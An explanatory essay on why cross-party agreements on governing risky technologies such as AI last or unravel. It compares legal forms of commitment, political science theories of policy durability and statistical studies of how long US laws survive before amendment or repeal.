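# How cross-party agreement on governing risky technologies forms, lasts and breaks down

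## What a cross-party settlement is and what it takes to undo one

A cross-party settlement is a policy that rival parties each keep in force when they hold power, whatever their reasons. Many government commitments on risky technologies never become settlements. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order, a directive to federal agencies, on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has survived every change of president since Lyndon Johnson signed it. Part of the difference is legal, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature. But a president can also withdraw the United States from a treaty, and none has withdrawn from this one.

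A commitment is any undertaking on a technology, whether a law, a treaty, an order, a funding condition or a company's promise. It is durable if its substance, not only its name, survives at least one change of the party in power. If a law on safety tests stays on the books but no official reads the results, the policy has not survived. A policy that has lasted twenty years under a single party does not yet count as durable.

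People often use "consensus" to mean similar opinions among the voters of rival parties, agreement among party leaders, or a law that neither side repeals. These can exist separately. In polls, large majorities of Americans in both parties have long favored background checks on all gun sales, but Congress has never required them for every private sale. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, passed with no Republican votes. In 2017, when Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, their attempt to repeal it failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51, so it stayed in force without cross-party agreement. Its core counts as a settlement under the definition above, which may sound odd, but the definition separates whether a policy survived from why it did.

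In 2024, the United States had some agreement on AI policy but little AI law. Brookings, a Washington think tank, saw "general convergence" on the view that catastrophic risk from the most advanced systems was an important policy issue. It also counted 298 AI bills introduced since 2017, 183 of them after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, but Congress had passed no comprehensive law.

### How a commitment ends

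Repeal is the most visible way to end a settlement, but there are others. A legislature can amend a law without repealing it, as Republicans did later in 2017 when they cut the Affordable Care Act's penalty for going without insurance to zero. Courts can change what a law does without any vote in the legislature. In 2023 the Supreme Court read "waters of the United States" in the Clean Water Act so narrowly that many wetlands lost federal protection. A state can withdraw from a treaty, and a company from a pledge. Congress can also leave a regulation in place but forbid the agency to spend money on carrying it out, an option that *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) lists for lawmakers. A law with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so it can end because nobody acts, as did the federal ban on assault weapons that Congress passed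 in 1994 for ten years.

Of the ways a settlement can end, non-enforcement is the hardest to detect by reading the statutes. In April 2024 Congress passed a bipartisan law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or have it banned in the United States, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. The deadline fell on 19 January, one day before Trump took office. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Is Defying the Law to Keep TikTok Alive*, the law allowed a single 90-day extension, but Trump had suspended enforcement three times by June. The legal publication Lawfare counted four further orders after the first, and more than nine months in which companies openly broke the law, relying only on the president's word.

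The attorney general, Pam Bondi, went further and wrote to the companies that her department was "irrevocably relinquishing" its legal claims against them. Zachary Price, a law professor quoted by CBS News, objected that a president may at most decline to enforce a statute and cannot legalize what it prohibits. In January 2026 a group of investors took control of TikTok's American business, leaving ByteDance with about a fifth of it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Ignoring the TikTok divestment law remains Trump's biggest abuse of power* (2026) argued that this still fell short of what Congress had required. Although the law had passed with bipartisan support and a unanimous court had upheld it, it did not bind the next president for a year, even though no part of it had been repealed.

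### Who must agree: from pledge to treaty

Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. In the United States, the number of veto players depends heavily on the legal form of a commitment.

Undoing a voluntary pledge takes no formal procedure. The leading AI developers made a pledge on safety and security to the Biden White House in July 2023. Any of them could have dropped it without permission, and a new administration could have stopped bringing it up.

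A sitting president can generally revoke or change any earlier executive order alone, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*. In January 2025, Trump rescinded 78 Biden orders and memoranda with one signature, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. This did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under those orders, and Trump told two White House councils to review those actions separately. Congress can turn an order into law, as it did with the American AI Initiative, which Trump had set up by order in his first term.

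An agency rule is slower to remove. Agencies issue rules under powers Congress has given them, and the rules bind companies as a statute does. To rescind one, an agency must normally publish a proposal, invite public comments, answer the significant ones and publish a final decision, the same steps it took to make the rule. Anyone the change harms can then go to court. According to Bowers and Sheffner, judges look for good reasons, an explanation of the change, an answer to the earlier factual findings, and attention to people who had come to rely on the old rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's attempt to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the agency had not justified the change. Congress can overturn a recent rule more quickly under the Congressional Review Act, which requires only a simple majority in each house and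 the president's signature.

These protections have weakened. Agencies may skip public comment for "good cause", which courts have treated as an exception for emergencies. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that about 31% of final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025 were issued without public comment. Many such changes take effect at once, so a company can stop complying long before a judge decides whether the repeal was legal. Courts have resisted in some cases. In 2026 a federal court struck down much of a rule on immigration appeals that the Justice Department had issued without prior comment, and the government appealed.

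Unlike all of these, a funding rider, a condition that Congress attaches to a spending bill, usually lapses unless its supporters get it renewed each year. GAO, the auditing office that works for Congress, presumes that everything in a spending act lasts only for the year the act covers. Careful wording can overcome that presumption, and GAO (1997) judged a rider on rights of way to be permanent. Without such wording, an opponent only has to keep the clause out of next year's bill.

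Repealing a statute takes a majority vote in both the House and the Senate and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. But ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes three-fifths of all senators, normally 60 of 100 (Congressional Research Service, *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*), so 41 senators can usually block a repeal. Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009, and will still need Republican votes for most legislation. The same rule makes new statutes hard to pass, which is one reason presidents issue orders instead.

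The Senate's 60-vote practice also has gaps. Budget reconciliation bills need only a simple majority, so a party with 51 senators can cut funding for a law that it could not repeal. A simple majority can also override the Senate's rules, and some Democratic senators want to weaken the filibuster this way. The 60-vote practice is itself a kind of settlement, and either party could end it.

Treaties are an exception to this pattern. Two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty before the United States can join it, the highest threshold for any type of settlement discussed here, but the Constitution does not mention leaving one. In the nineteenth century, presidents and Congress mostly shared the decision to leave. Withdrawal by the president alone became the norm during the twentieth, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026).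 Courts have repeatedly declined to rule on whether this is constitutional. The Senate unanimously approved the United Nations climate convention in 1992, but Trump did not consult the Senate before announcing in January 2026 that the United States would leave. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues that leaving a treaty should require the same level of consent as joining it, but no court has adopted his rule, according to Nevitt and Patel's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026).

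In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without Senate approval or an act of Congress, the first and so far only such prohibition for any treaty. Justice Department lawyers had claimed in 2020 that Congress has no power to restrict treaty withdrawal, and nobody has tested the question in court.

Presidents can also make international agreements without the Senate, and a later president can undo these as easily as executive orders. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Trump left it, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Roll Call's *The Senate’s treaty oversight has atrophied just as it’s needed most* quotes a 2022 warning from Marco Rubio, then a senator, that such deals were "very likely to vanish with the election of a new president".

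### Britain and coalition governments

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can repeal almost any statute. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them permanently, and no parliament can bind the next. A law's survival after a change of government is therefore more informative in Britain than in the United States. A US law may survive because a new majority that opposes it lacks the 60 senators generally needed to repeal it, whereas a new British government has usually had the votes for repeal and has chosen not to use them, out of conviction, fear of the voters or lack of time.

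Where several parties govern together, as in Germany and the Netherlands, repeal normally needs the consent of every coalition partner, so a small party can protect a policy that the largest one dislikes. Elections also rarely replace all the governing parties at once. In Germany this happened only once between 1949 and 2025, in 1998. A policy in such a system can last for decades without its opponents ever controlling the whole government, which makes its durability harder to judge.

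### One duty written six ways

Suppose a government wants developers to test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before release and to hand over the results. The table shows how that duty would look in each American form.

| Form | How the duty might read | What the next government must do to remove it | How the duty could fade without removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Developers promise publicly to test and share results | Nothing | Companies test less and report less |
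| Executive order | The president uses an existing statute to demand results | Sign a new order | Agencies stop asking for results |
| Agency rule | An agency requires tests under powers Congress gave it | Propose repeal, take comments, give reasons, win in court | The agency brings no cases |
| Funding rider | Congress bars agencies from buying untested models this year | Keep the clause out of the next spending act | Officials accept token tests |
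| Statute | Congress requires tests and sets fines | Pass a repeal through the House, find 60 senators, sign it | The president suspends enforcement, or Congress cuts the testing office's budget |
| Treaty | Member states promise to require tests at home | The president gives notice under the exit clause | Officials stop attending and reporting |

The Biden administration used the two weakest forms, company pledges in July 2023 and an executive order that October. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense, to make developers share safety test results with the government. Brookings warned in 2024 that revoking the order would end one of the only binding transparency rules for the most powerful models, but said the pledges might suit a second Trump administration because they burden companies so little. A weaker form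 can therefore outlast a stronger one if opponents see little reason to remove it.

A settlement can also combine legal forms. A testing treaty would probably need a statute to bind companies, and that statute would remain in force if a president left the treaty. Opponents would have to repeal it separately.

### What the evidence can show

Legal form determines how hard a commitment is to undo, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone will try. Several kinds of evidence bear on that question, including statistical studies and histories of single cases. Statistical studies follow hundreds or thousands of laws and can estimate which features go with survival. But they detect only endings recorded in the statute book, so they would count a law as surviving even if it went unenforced, as the TikTok ban did. Histories of single cases can explain why politicians kept a policy they had once opposed,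 but historians tend to pick famous cases, which are often the ones that lasted. A feature common to long-lived settlements therefore proves little until one has checked whether the failed ones had it too.

Surveys measure what voters think now. Experiments that tell only some respondents a party leader's position can establish that the position changes opinions, at least for the length of the questionnaire. Neither method covers a legislature's decision on whether to repeal a measure. The record of AI safety commitments includes such decisions, but it is short, with only one change of party in the White House and one in Downing Street since 2023.

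Britain's economic settlement after 1945 did not involve a risky technology, but few technology cases offer so many changes of government followed by a clear break. Power passed between the same two parties in 1951, 1964, 1970 and 1974, and each could have undone the other's main laws with a simple majority. A government set on ending much of the settlement took office only in 1979. The analogy is weakest on what voters could see. Millions of people knew what full employment and free health care did for them, but voters don't see the accidents that a safety rule prevents.

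## Theories of why political settlements last or break

In the theory of policy feedback, a policy creates groups, habits and investments that later strengthen or undermine it. Whether voters can see the policy's benefits matters more in this theory than in the others, which emphasize who holds a veto, what rival parties expect of each other, or whether a president has claimed the issue. The theories conflict on some basic points, including whether frequent changes of government help or hurt a settlement.

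### Policies that build their own defenders

In 1935 the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) describes how this happens. Some policies give people a reason to organize. Congress granted pensions to Civil War veterans, who then organized to demand better ones. Sweden let trade unions run unemployment funds, which gave workers a practical reason to join a union. Other policies lead people who never join a group to take jobs, buy houses and plan their retirement around a rule, which makes the rule harder to change. Pierson calls this lock-in.

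Pierson's best illustration compares two conservative leaders of the 1980s, Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. Since 1939 the American Social Security system has paid current pensions out of current workers' contributions. Switching to a private system, in which workers save for themselves, would have made one generation pay for both its parents' retirement and its own, so Reagan could not carry out any major privatization. Britain had no mature earnings-related state pension, because Conservative and Labour governments had alternated in power in the 1960s and 1970s, and Thatcher was able to shift much pension provision into private hands. If Pierson is right, a policy is most vulnerable in its first years, and repeated early reversals can prevent it from ever becoming established.

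Pierson borrowed the conditions for lock-in from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied why an inferior technology can keep its lead. Lock-in is likely where set-up costs are large, people improve with practice, each user gains from others making the same choice, and people back whatever they expect to win. In a later article, Pierson (2000) argued that these conditions are especially common in politics. A citizen who dislikes a law cannot opt out of it the way an employee with a bad boss can look for another job. Voters also act rarely and struggle to tell which policy caused which result. A bad policy can therefore be as durable as a good one.

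Most safety rules have no group like the veterans or the pensioners to defend them. *Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) is more relevant to these rules because, according to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008), it covers reforms that serve the general public and have no powerful interest group behind them. Kelman helped to lead one of the book's six cases, the overhaul of federal purchasing in the 1990s. Patashnik found that the reforms that lasted had destroyed the old "policy subsystem", the cluster of agencies, committees and lobbies that ran the field. Airline deregulation is the clearest example. Congress freed fares and routes in 1978 and closed the agency that had controlled them. Airlines rebuilt their networks, some old carriers failed, and few companies still had a stake in the old rules.

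The Tax Reform Act of 1986, by contrast, eroded. It traded lower rates for fewer loopholes but left in place the congressional tax committees and the lobbyists around them. George H. W. Bush pushed for new corporate tax breaks after winning the presidency in 1988, although Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) point out in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that his victory might have been expected to keep the act safe, since he was vice president when it passed.

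Patashnik and Zelizer use cases like this to argue that feedback is "contingent, conditional, and contested". Opponents can cut a program's funding or pass a later law that leaves it without effect. New rules also give their opponents a reason to organize. Pierson cites the regulatory laws of the early 1970s, which covered many industries at once and so drove American companies into shared lobbies such as the Business Roundtable. Jacobs and Mettler, in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, studied opinion on the Affordable Care Act and concluded that feedback does not always occur and that other political forces can offset it. *How long do policy changes matter*, a study mainly of referendums in US states, is more damaging to the theory. It found that policies persisted but found no evidence that they created their own support. The pattern fitted a simpler explanation, that people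 stop thinking about the issue. Pierson conceded in 1993 that nobody knew how common feedback was. Feedback still explains pensions better than it explains rules whose beneficiaries do not know they have benefited.

### When nobody can change the policy

A policy can also last without any defenders if its opponents never assemble the votes to change it. Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) bases a general theory on veto players, the actors whose agreement is needed to change policy. They may be institutional, such as a president or a second chamber, or partisan, such as the parties in a coalition. Policy becomes harder to change as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their aims, and more united internally.

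Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) applied similar reasoning to Congress. In his account, the decisive legislator is usually the one whose vote ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one who completes a simple majority. Leaving the House aside, suppose the 100 senators stand in a line from most liberal to most conservative, and each policy sits somewhere along that line. With a liberal president, policy can move left only if 60 senators agree to end debate, so the 60th senator from the left must consent. It can move right only if 67 senators override the president's veto, so the 34th from the left must consent. Every policy between the 34th and 60th senators therefore stays where it is. With a conservative president, the same is true of policies between the 41st and 67th.

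A policy between the 41st and the 60th senator is therefore safe under both the liberal and the conservative president, while one at the position of the 36th is safe only until the conservative takes office. On this view, a law at the edge of what one president could protect is the kind that fails at the first change of government.

Family leave shows how a majority can want a change and still not get it. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare place the old policy, with no national right to leave, between the positions of the middle legislator and the legislator whose vote was needed to override a veto. George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992, and Bill Clinton signed one within weeks of taking office in 1993. According to the slides, moderate policies are hard to change, and when policy does shift, it often shifts a long way.

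If this is the whole explanation, a law's long survival is not evidence of agreement, and a landslide or a weaker filibuster could quickly end the law. But Britain is a serious problem for the theory, because new governments there have usually had the votes to repeal their rivals' laws and have left many in place. The theory also concerns formal changes to the law, so it does little to explain non-enforcement, such as that of the TikTok ban.

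### Compromise between parties that take turns

One explanation for why a party leaves its rival's laws in place when it could repeal them comes from the economist Anthony Downs, who argued in 1957 that two parties interested only in winning will adopt the same policy, the one the median voter prefers. Alesina (1988), in *Macroeconomics and Politics*, called the assumption that parties care only about winning fairly extreme. Parties with policy goals of their own may promise moderation during a campaign, but once elected they have no immediate reason to keep the promise. In another article that year, Alesina argued that repeated competition can give them a reason, because a party that abandons moderation can expect its rival to do the same later.

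Dixit, Grossman and Gul, in *A Theory of Political Compromise*, developed this into a model in which two parties divide a fixed pie in each of an endless series of periods. The party in power decides the division, and the parties' strength rises and falls by chance.

A ruling party can impose its ideal policy, worth 1 to itself and 0 to its rival, or keep a compromise worth c to each. It stays in power for the next period with probability p. Both parties value a gain next period at d times the same gain today, so more patient parties have a d closer to 1. Once a ruling party breaks the compromise, each party imposes its ideal policy whenever it rules.

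Let W be the total value, after a breach, of being the party in power, and L the value of being out of power:

W = 1 + d[pW + (1 − p)L]

L = 0 + d[pL + (1 − p)W]

Adding the equations gives W + L = 1/(1 − d). Subtracting the second from the first gives W − L = 1/(1 − d(2p − 1)). W is half the sum of those two results. Keeping the compromise forever is worth c/(1 − d). The ruling party therefore keeps it if

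c ≥ ½[1 + (1 − d)/(1 − d(2p − 1))]

The table shows the smallest c at which compromise holds.

| Chance of keeping power (p) | Patient parties (d = 0.9) | Impatient parties (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

If the parties are patient and have even odds of holding power, a breach is worth 5.5 in total and the compromise is worth 10c, so c must be at least 0.55 for the compromise to last. If the ruling party has a 90% chance of staying in power, a breach is worth about 6.8, and c must be at least about 0.68. A party that expects to stay in power has less reason to compromise because retaliation is unlikely to come soon.

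In this model, compromise can hold only if it is worth more than half to each side. Whether it is depends on how much the parties dislike extremes. Suppose policies lie on a line from 0 to 1, with one party's ideal at each end. If each party's loss grows with the square of its distance from its ideal, the halfway policy is worth 0.75 to both, and patient parties will keep it until p passes about 0.94. If losses grow only in proportion to distance, the halfway policy is worth exactly half, and compromise fails.

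In *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), the published version of the theory, Dixit, Grossman and Gul found that supermajority rules meant to restrain the ruling party can lead to less compromise, which counts against the veto-player account. The squared-loss example gives the same result. Suppose a constitutional rule makes any ruling party move at least a fifth of the way towards its rival. A party that breaks the compromise now gets 0.96 while in power and 0.36 while out of it. At p = 0.9 and d = 0.9, the breach is worth about 7.7 and the compromise 7.5, so the party breaks it. Without the rule, the breach was worth only 6.8 and the compromise held. Parties stayed moderate because losing office would hurt them, and the rule reduced that harm. Acemoglu (2017) makes a related point in *Political Economy Lecture 12*, that greater disagreement between parties can help to force one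 of them to adopt the policy voters want.

The evidence on whether politicians behave this way is mixed at best. Lee, Moretti and Butler, in *Credibility and Policy Convergence*, used close elections to the US House to test whether members moderate their votes when the other party is strong in their district, and found that they do not. But this result is about individual members, and parties may still keep a bargain over a particular law.

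The history of the US Congress is a harder objection to the model, in which closer competition should help compromise. The political scientist Frances Lee told the Pittsburgh radio station WESA that Democrats held the majority in Congress for 46 of the 50 years after the New Deal. Republicans saw no path to a majority and had little choice but to negotiate. The bargaining began to break down after 1980, when Republicans unexpectedly won the Senate and control of Congress came within reach of both parties. This only partly conflicts with the model, because Lee describes a weak party taking what it could get, while the model concerns a strong party's restraint. But the model also treats p as fixed. In a close contest, helping the other side pass legislation may make a party lose the next election, in which case cooperation itself changes p.

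### Protecting a policy before losing office

A government that doubts its rivals' restraint can try to limit what they could do in office. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, Moravcsik (2000) asked why any government would let an international court judge how it treats its own citizens. In the negotiations over the European Convention on Human Rights, new and insecure democracies such as Italy and West Germany favored binding enforcement, while Britain and other long-established democracies resisted it. Moravcsik argues that because enforcement takes away some of a government's freedom, a government will accept it only if it fears what a future government might do. In his account, the new democracies wanted protection against a return of dictatorship.

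Simmons, another political scientist, looked for the same motive in worldwide data on six core United Nations human rights treaties and found little evidence of it. The strongest evidence was for governments responding to outside influence, though Simmons still considered Moravcsik's account persuasive for Europe. How well a treaty binds later governments also depends on its exit clause. If a US president can withdraw from a treaty acting alone, it binds that president's successors less than Moravcsik's argument would suggest.

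A government can insulate a policy by giving it to an independent agency or fixing its procedures in law. In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, de Figueiredo (2001) argued that earlier writers had ignored how much parties differ in their chances of returning to power. In an invented example, a program is worth 1 to a party in each year it runs, but without protection it runs only while that party governs. Protection keeps the program running permanently but also limits the party's own control over it, which cuts its value to 0.7 a year. Protection therefore benefits a party that expects to govern 40% of the time, which would otherwise average 0.4 a year, but not one that expects to govern 80% of the time, which would average 0.8. Parties that hold power briefly and do not expect to regain it have the most reason to insulate their policies.

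Patashnik and Zelizer argue that the arrangements a winning coalition writes into a law stay fixed while coalitions change. The losing side also often gets some of its own preferences into the same law, which it can build on later.

### Different reasons for the same rule

The philosopher John Rawls thought a lasting settlement needs more than the interests and power discussed so far. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) argues that a political order based only on self-interest or group interest is a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts until the balance of power shifts. Rawls wanted people with different beliefs to endorse the same basic principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. For example, Catholics might support such principles from within their natural law tradition, and secular humanists might support similar ones on other grounds (Legal Theory Lexicon, 2004).

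The compromise model partly supports Rawls's worry. In the model, a truce worth 0.6 to each side holds between patient parties with equal chances of keeping power, but fails when the ruling party's chance rises to 90%. The truce can survive any number of changes of government if both sides keep expecting to lose sometimes, so a truce based on self-interest is not always as fragile as Rawls supposed.

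Rawls was writing about constitutional principles, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of agreement is more useful for a single safety rule. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observed that people often agree on a particular result without agreeing on why it is right. Some people may want to protect endangered species because they think humans owe it to nature, and others because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Sunstein argued that people who disagree about an abstraction can move to something more specific, and that this is an important source of social stability.

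Such an agreement gives little guidance on new cases. Suppose legislators agree that AI developers must report serious incidents, some because they want to protect consumers and others because they want to catch foreign hackers. If a new kind of incident harms consumers but has nothing to do with security, they may not agree that the duty covers it. One side may also lose interest if the threat it cared about fades. A rule of this type should work well while the technology stays the same, but AI has kept changing.

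### How an issue becomes partisan

In partisan sorting, an issue that once divided each party internally comes to divide the parties from each other. Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, traced this process through racial desegregation in the United States. In 1964 a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats in Congress voted for the Civil Rights Act, but that year the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who had voted against it, for president. In Carmines and Stimson's sequence, politicians change position first. Voters then notice where each party stands, their feelings about the parties shift, and finally their views on the issue line up with their party's.

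On this account, support from voters of both parties does little to protect a policy, because politicians split first and the public follows later. The order varies by issue. The religious right is a common counterexample, since activists outside the party leadership did much to move the Republicans on abortion and related questions. Experiments on party cues, the signals by which supporters learn which side is theirs, test part of the sequence more directly.

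Presidents can start the process by taking up an issue. In *Dividers, not uniters*, Lee (2008) examined the Senate from 1981 to 2004 and argued that presidential leadership tends to deepen party disagreement on the issues a president champions. A president's success helps members of the president's party but does little for the other party's members and may hurt them, so senators can oppose a proposal they would otherwise have accepted. Presidents may also choose issues that already divide the parties, a possibility Lee took up in an appendix to *Beyond Ideology* (2009). If that fully explains the pattern, a president's silence would do little to keep an issue bipartisan.

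Some settlements break because an issue suddenly attracts attention, whichever party is in power. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call the pattern of long stability and sudden change "punctuated equilibrium". Writing with True in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, they describe slow periods, when each push provokes a counter-push, and rapid ones, when each change prompts more. One of the main cases in Baumgartner and Jones's *Agendas and Instability* is American civilian nuclear power. In the 1950s one agency and one congressional committee ran the field, and press coverage was mostly admiring. Critics later took their doubts about safety to the courts, the states and other committees. Congress abolished the agency in 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

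Such bursts differ in how deeply they change policy, and the political scientist Peter Hall's distinction between changing a policy's settings, its instruments and its goals helps to tell them apart. Baumgartner and Jones, writing with James True, acknowledged that their theory cannot make specific predictions for particular policy issues. It gives reason to expect that a quiet settlement will someday face a burst of attention, but it cannot be used to predict when.

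### Rival predictions

The theories disagree most about how frequent changes of government affect a settlement. Studies of how long laws survive can test some of their predictions, but testing the others requires histories of particular cases.

| Theory | Why a settlement lasts | What breaks it | Effect of frequent changes of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy feedback | Groups and investments depend on it | Opponents organize or cut its funds before it takes root | Harmful early, much less so later |
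| Veto players and pivots | Nobody can assemble the votes to change it | A landslide, or a weaker filibuster | Small, unless the pivotal legislators change |
| Repeated compromise | Each party fears retaliation | One party becomes confident of staying in power | Helpful |
| Insulation | A government protected it before losing office | A successor finds a legal exit or withholds money | Encourages parties to insulate, especially weaker ones |
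| Agreement for different reasons | Each side has its own grounds for the rule | A new case splits the sides, or one side's reason fades | Small while both sides' reasons hold |
| Partisan sorting | Neither party has made the issue its own | A president or party leader claims it | Harmful if new presidents take up the issue |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Few outsiders pay attention | Critics redefine the issue and find a new audience | No direct effect |

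## Statistical studies of which laws survive

Political scientists have tested parts of these theories on American federal law. They record when Congress passed each law and when, if ever, a later Congress amended or repealed it, then look for conditions associated with laws lasting longer. Epidemiologists use the same method, survival analysis, to study how long patients live and whether a drug helps. Its basic quantity is the hazard, the chance that Congress will amend or repeal a law in a given year if it has not already done so.

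Suppose Congress passes 1,000 laws at once and then starts repealing them.

| Year | Laws standing at the start | Laws repealed that year | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| 3 | 720 | 72 | 10% |

Researchers usually report how much some condition raises or lowers the hazard, which is the chance that a law still in force will be repealed in a given year. Suppose Congress passes 1,000 laws, and the hazard is 10% in year 1, 20% in year 2 and 10% in year 3. Congress repeals 100 laws in year 1 but only 72 in year 3, because fewer are left, and 648 survive all three years. If a condition cuts the hazard by 25%, the yearly figures become 7.5%, 15% and 7.5%, and about 727 laws survive.

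The overall hazard can fall even if no individual law becomes safer. Suppose half of the 1,000 laws are fragile, with a 20% hazard every year, and half are sturdy, with a 1% hazard. The overall hazard is 10.5% in the first year. Ten years later, about 54 fragile laws and 452 sturdy ones remain, and the overall hazard is about 3% because most of the fragile laws have gone. The same decline would appear if laws gradually built up defenders, as policy feedback theory holds, so a falling hazard alone cannot confirm that theory.

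### Laws that Congress amends

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how long major laws last before Congress amends them. Laws passed under divided government, when one party holds the presidency and the other at least one house of Congress, were amended sooner than laws passed when one party controlled the presidency and both houses. Disagreement between the House and the Senate when a law passed also shortened the time before it was amended. Maltzman and Shipan argue that a united coalition can write a more coherent law and protect it against later change.

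In *Are bipartisan policies more sustainable?*, Brendan Nyhan (2009) found that Congress was also more likely to amend long laws and laws that had passed by narrow margins. In *Stepping on Congress*, Maltzman, Mark and colleagues (2014) found that divided government and disagreement between the two houses make courts more likely to interpret a law.

These results fit poorly with the idea that compromise produces stable policy, but an amended law has not necessarily failed. Maltzman and Shipan studied how long the original bargain stayed unchanged, and a later Congress can change a bargain by strengthening the law. The modern Clean Air Act has lasted since 1970, although Congress amended it heavily in 1977 and 1990. The 1990 amendments added limits on the pollution that causes acid rain.

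According to a project report on this research, reproduced on Grantome, companies that expect Congress to rescind or revise a law have less reason to invest in complying with it. If that is right, a law that looks temporary attracts less of the investment that would later make it hard to remove, so the expectation that it won't last makes its removal more likely.

### Laws that Congress repeals

*The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (LegBranch, 2010) describes a study in which the political scientist Jordan Ragusa used a legal database to find every formal repeal of provisions in a standard list of landmark laws from 1951 to 2006. The risk of repeal rose for about ten years (five two-year Congresses) after enactment and then fell steadily. In Pierson's account of policy feedback, a policy is weakest when it is new, and Ragusa's data suggest that this early period can last a decade.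 One likely reason for the rise is that the politicians who passed a law are often still in office for its first few years.

Ragusa found that laws passed under divided government were more durable, though the difference appeared only over a long enough follow-up period. Divided government in a later Congress also lowered the hazard of repeal by an estimated 25%. The hazard was 20% lower if the party that had passed the law still controlled at least one house.

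Ragusa counted a law as repealed if Congress had struck out even one provision, so the estimates are easy to misunderstand. In August 2010 Ragusa applied the model to the new Affordable Care Act, assuming that it had about 1,300 provisions. The estimated chance of some repeal was 52% in the next Congress if Republicans won only the House, and 69% in the Congress after that if they went on to win full control of government. Republicans won the House that November, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a tax-reporting requirement in the act that many Democrats also disliked. By Ragusa's measure the law counted as repealed in its second year, although its subsidies and insurance rules were intact.

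Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, used a stricter measure. They searched newspapers and historical reference works for major repeals between 1877 and 2012 and found 89, about 1.3 per Congress, which came in bursts. In a summary for the London School of Economics, *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws is as important as looking* (2015), they reported that repeal was most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had recently returned to power after a long time in the minority.

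Party unity and time out of power reinforced each other. When Republicans took both houses in 1995, after four decades without a House majority, a one-standard-deviation increase in the party's unity would have raised the probability of repeal by 208% in the model. That increase is relative to a small starting probability. If the chance of repeal had been 2%, it would have risen to about 6%. For a majority that had controlled both houses throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

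This gives some support to the theory of repeated compromise, in which a party that expects to stay in power has little reason to accommodate its rival. Long one-party rule may leave behind many laws that the other side never accepted. Ragusa and Birkhead also found support for the veto-player account. Repeal was less likely when there was a wide gap between the House and the Senate and more likely when Congress shifted to the left or right, but the party factors had larger effects.

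Ragusa and Birkhead describe repeal as a long contest between the two parties, but some of their own examples fit this poorly. Congress repealed the Chinese Exclusion Acts in 1943, when China was a wartime ally. In 1999 majorities of both parties voted to repeal the main parts of the Glass-Steagall banking law, and a Democratic president signed the bill. Tax laws and wartime laws were also especially likely to be repealed, and wartime laws were often repealed soon after the war ended, when they had lost their purpose.

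Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017 after more than fifty symbolic votes against it, as Ragusa and Birkhead note in *Congress in Reverse*. They had full control of government, but they disagreed about what should replace the law, and they had already held the House for six years and the Senate for two. Earlier bursts of repeal had come when the majority party was united and had recently regained Congress after a long time in the minority.

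Congress can also end a program without repealing a famous law. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed every federal domestic program that began between 1971 and 2003 and separated those that had ended from those that officials had only merged or renamed. Many of the programs ended, and changes in the party makeup of Congress after a program's creation strongly influenced whether it survived. A safety program that depends on a small office and a yearly budget is probably more like these programs than like a landmark law.

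All these estimates come from the United States, so they cannot show how long a safety law would last in Britain, where repeal is much easier. Researchers have used survival methods abroad, but often to study things very unlike ordinary laws, such as the national constitutions in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*. Treaties are hard to study because there are so few comparable decisions, and one study of US treaty decisions had only 24.

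### Why divided government seems to help and hurt

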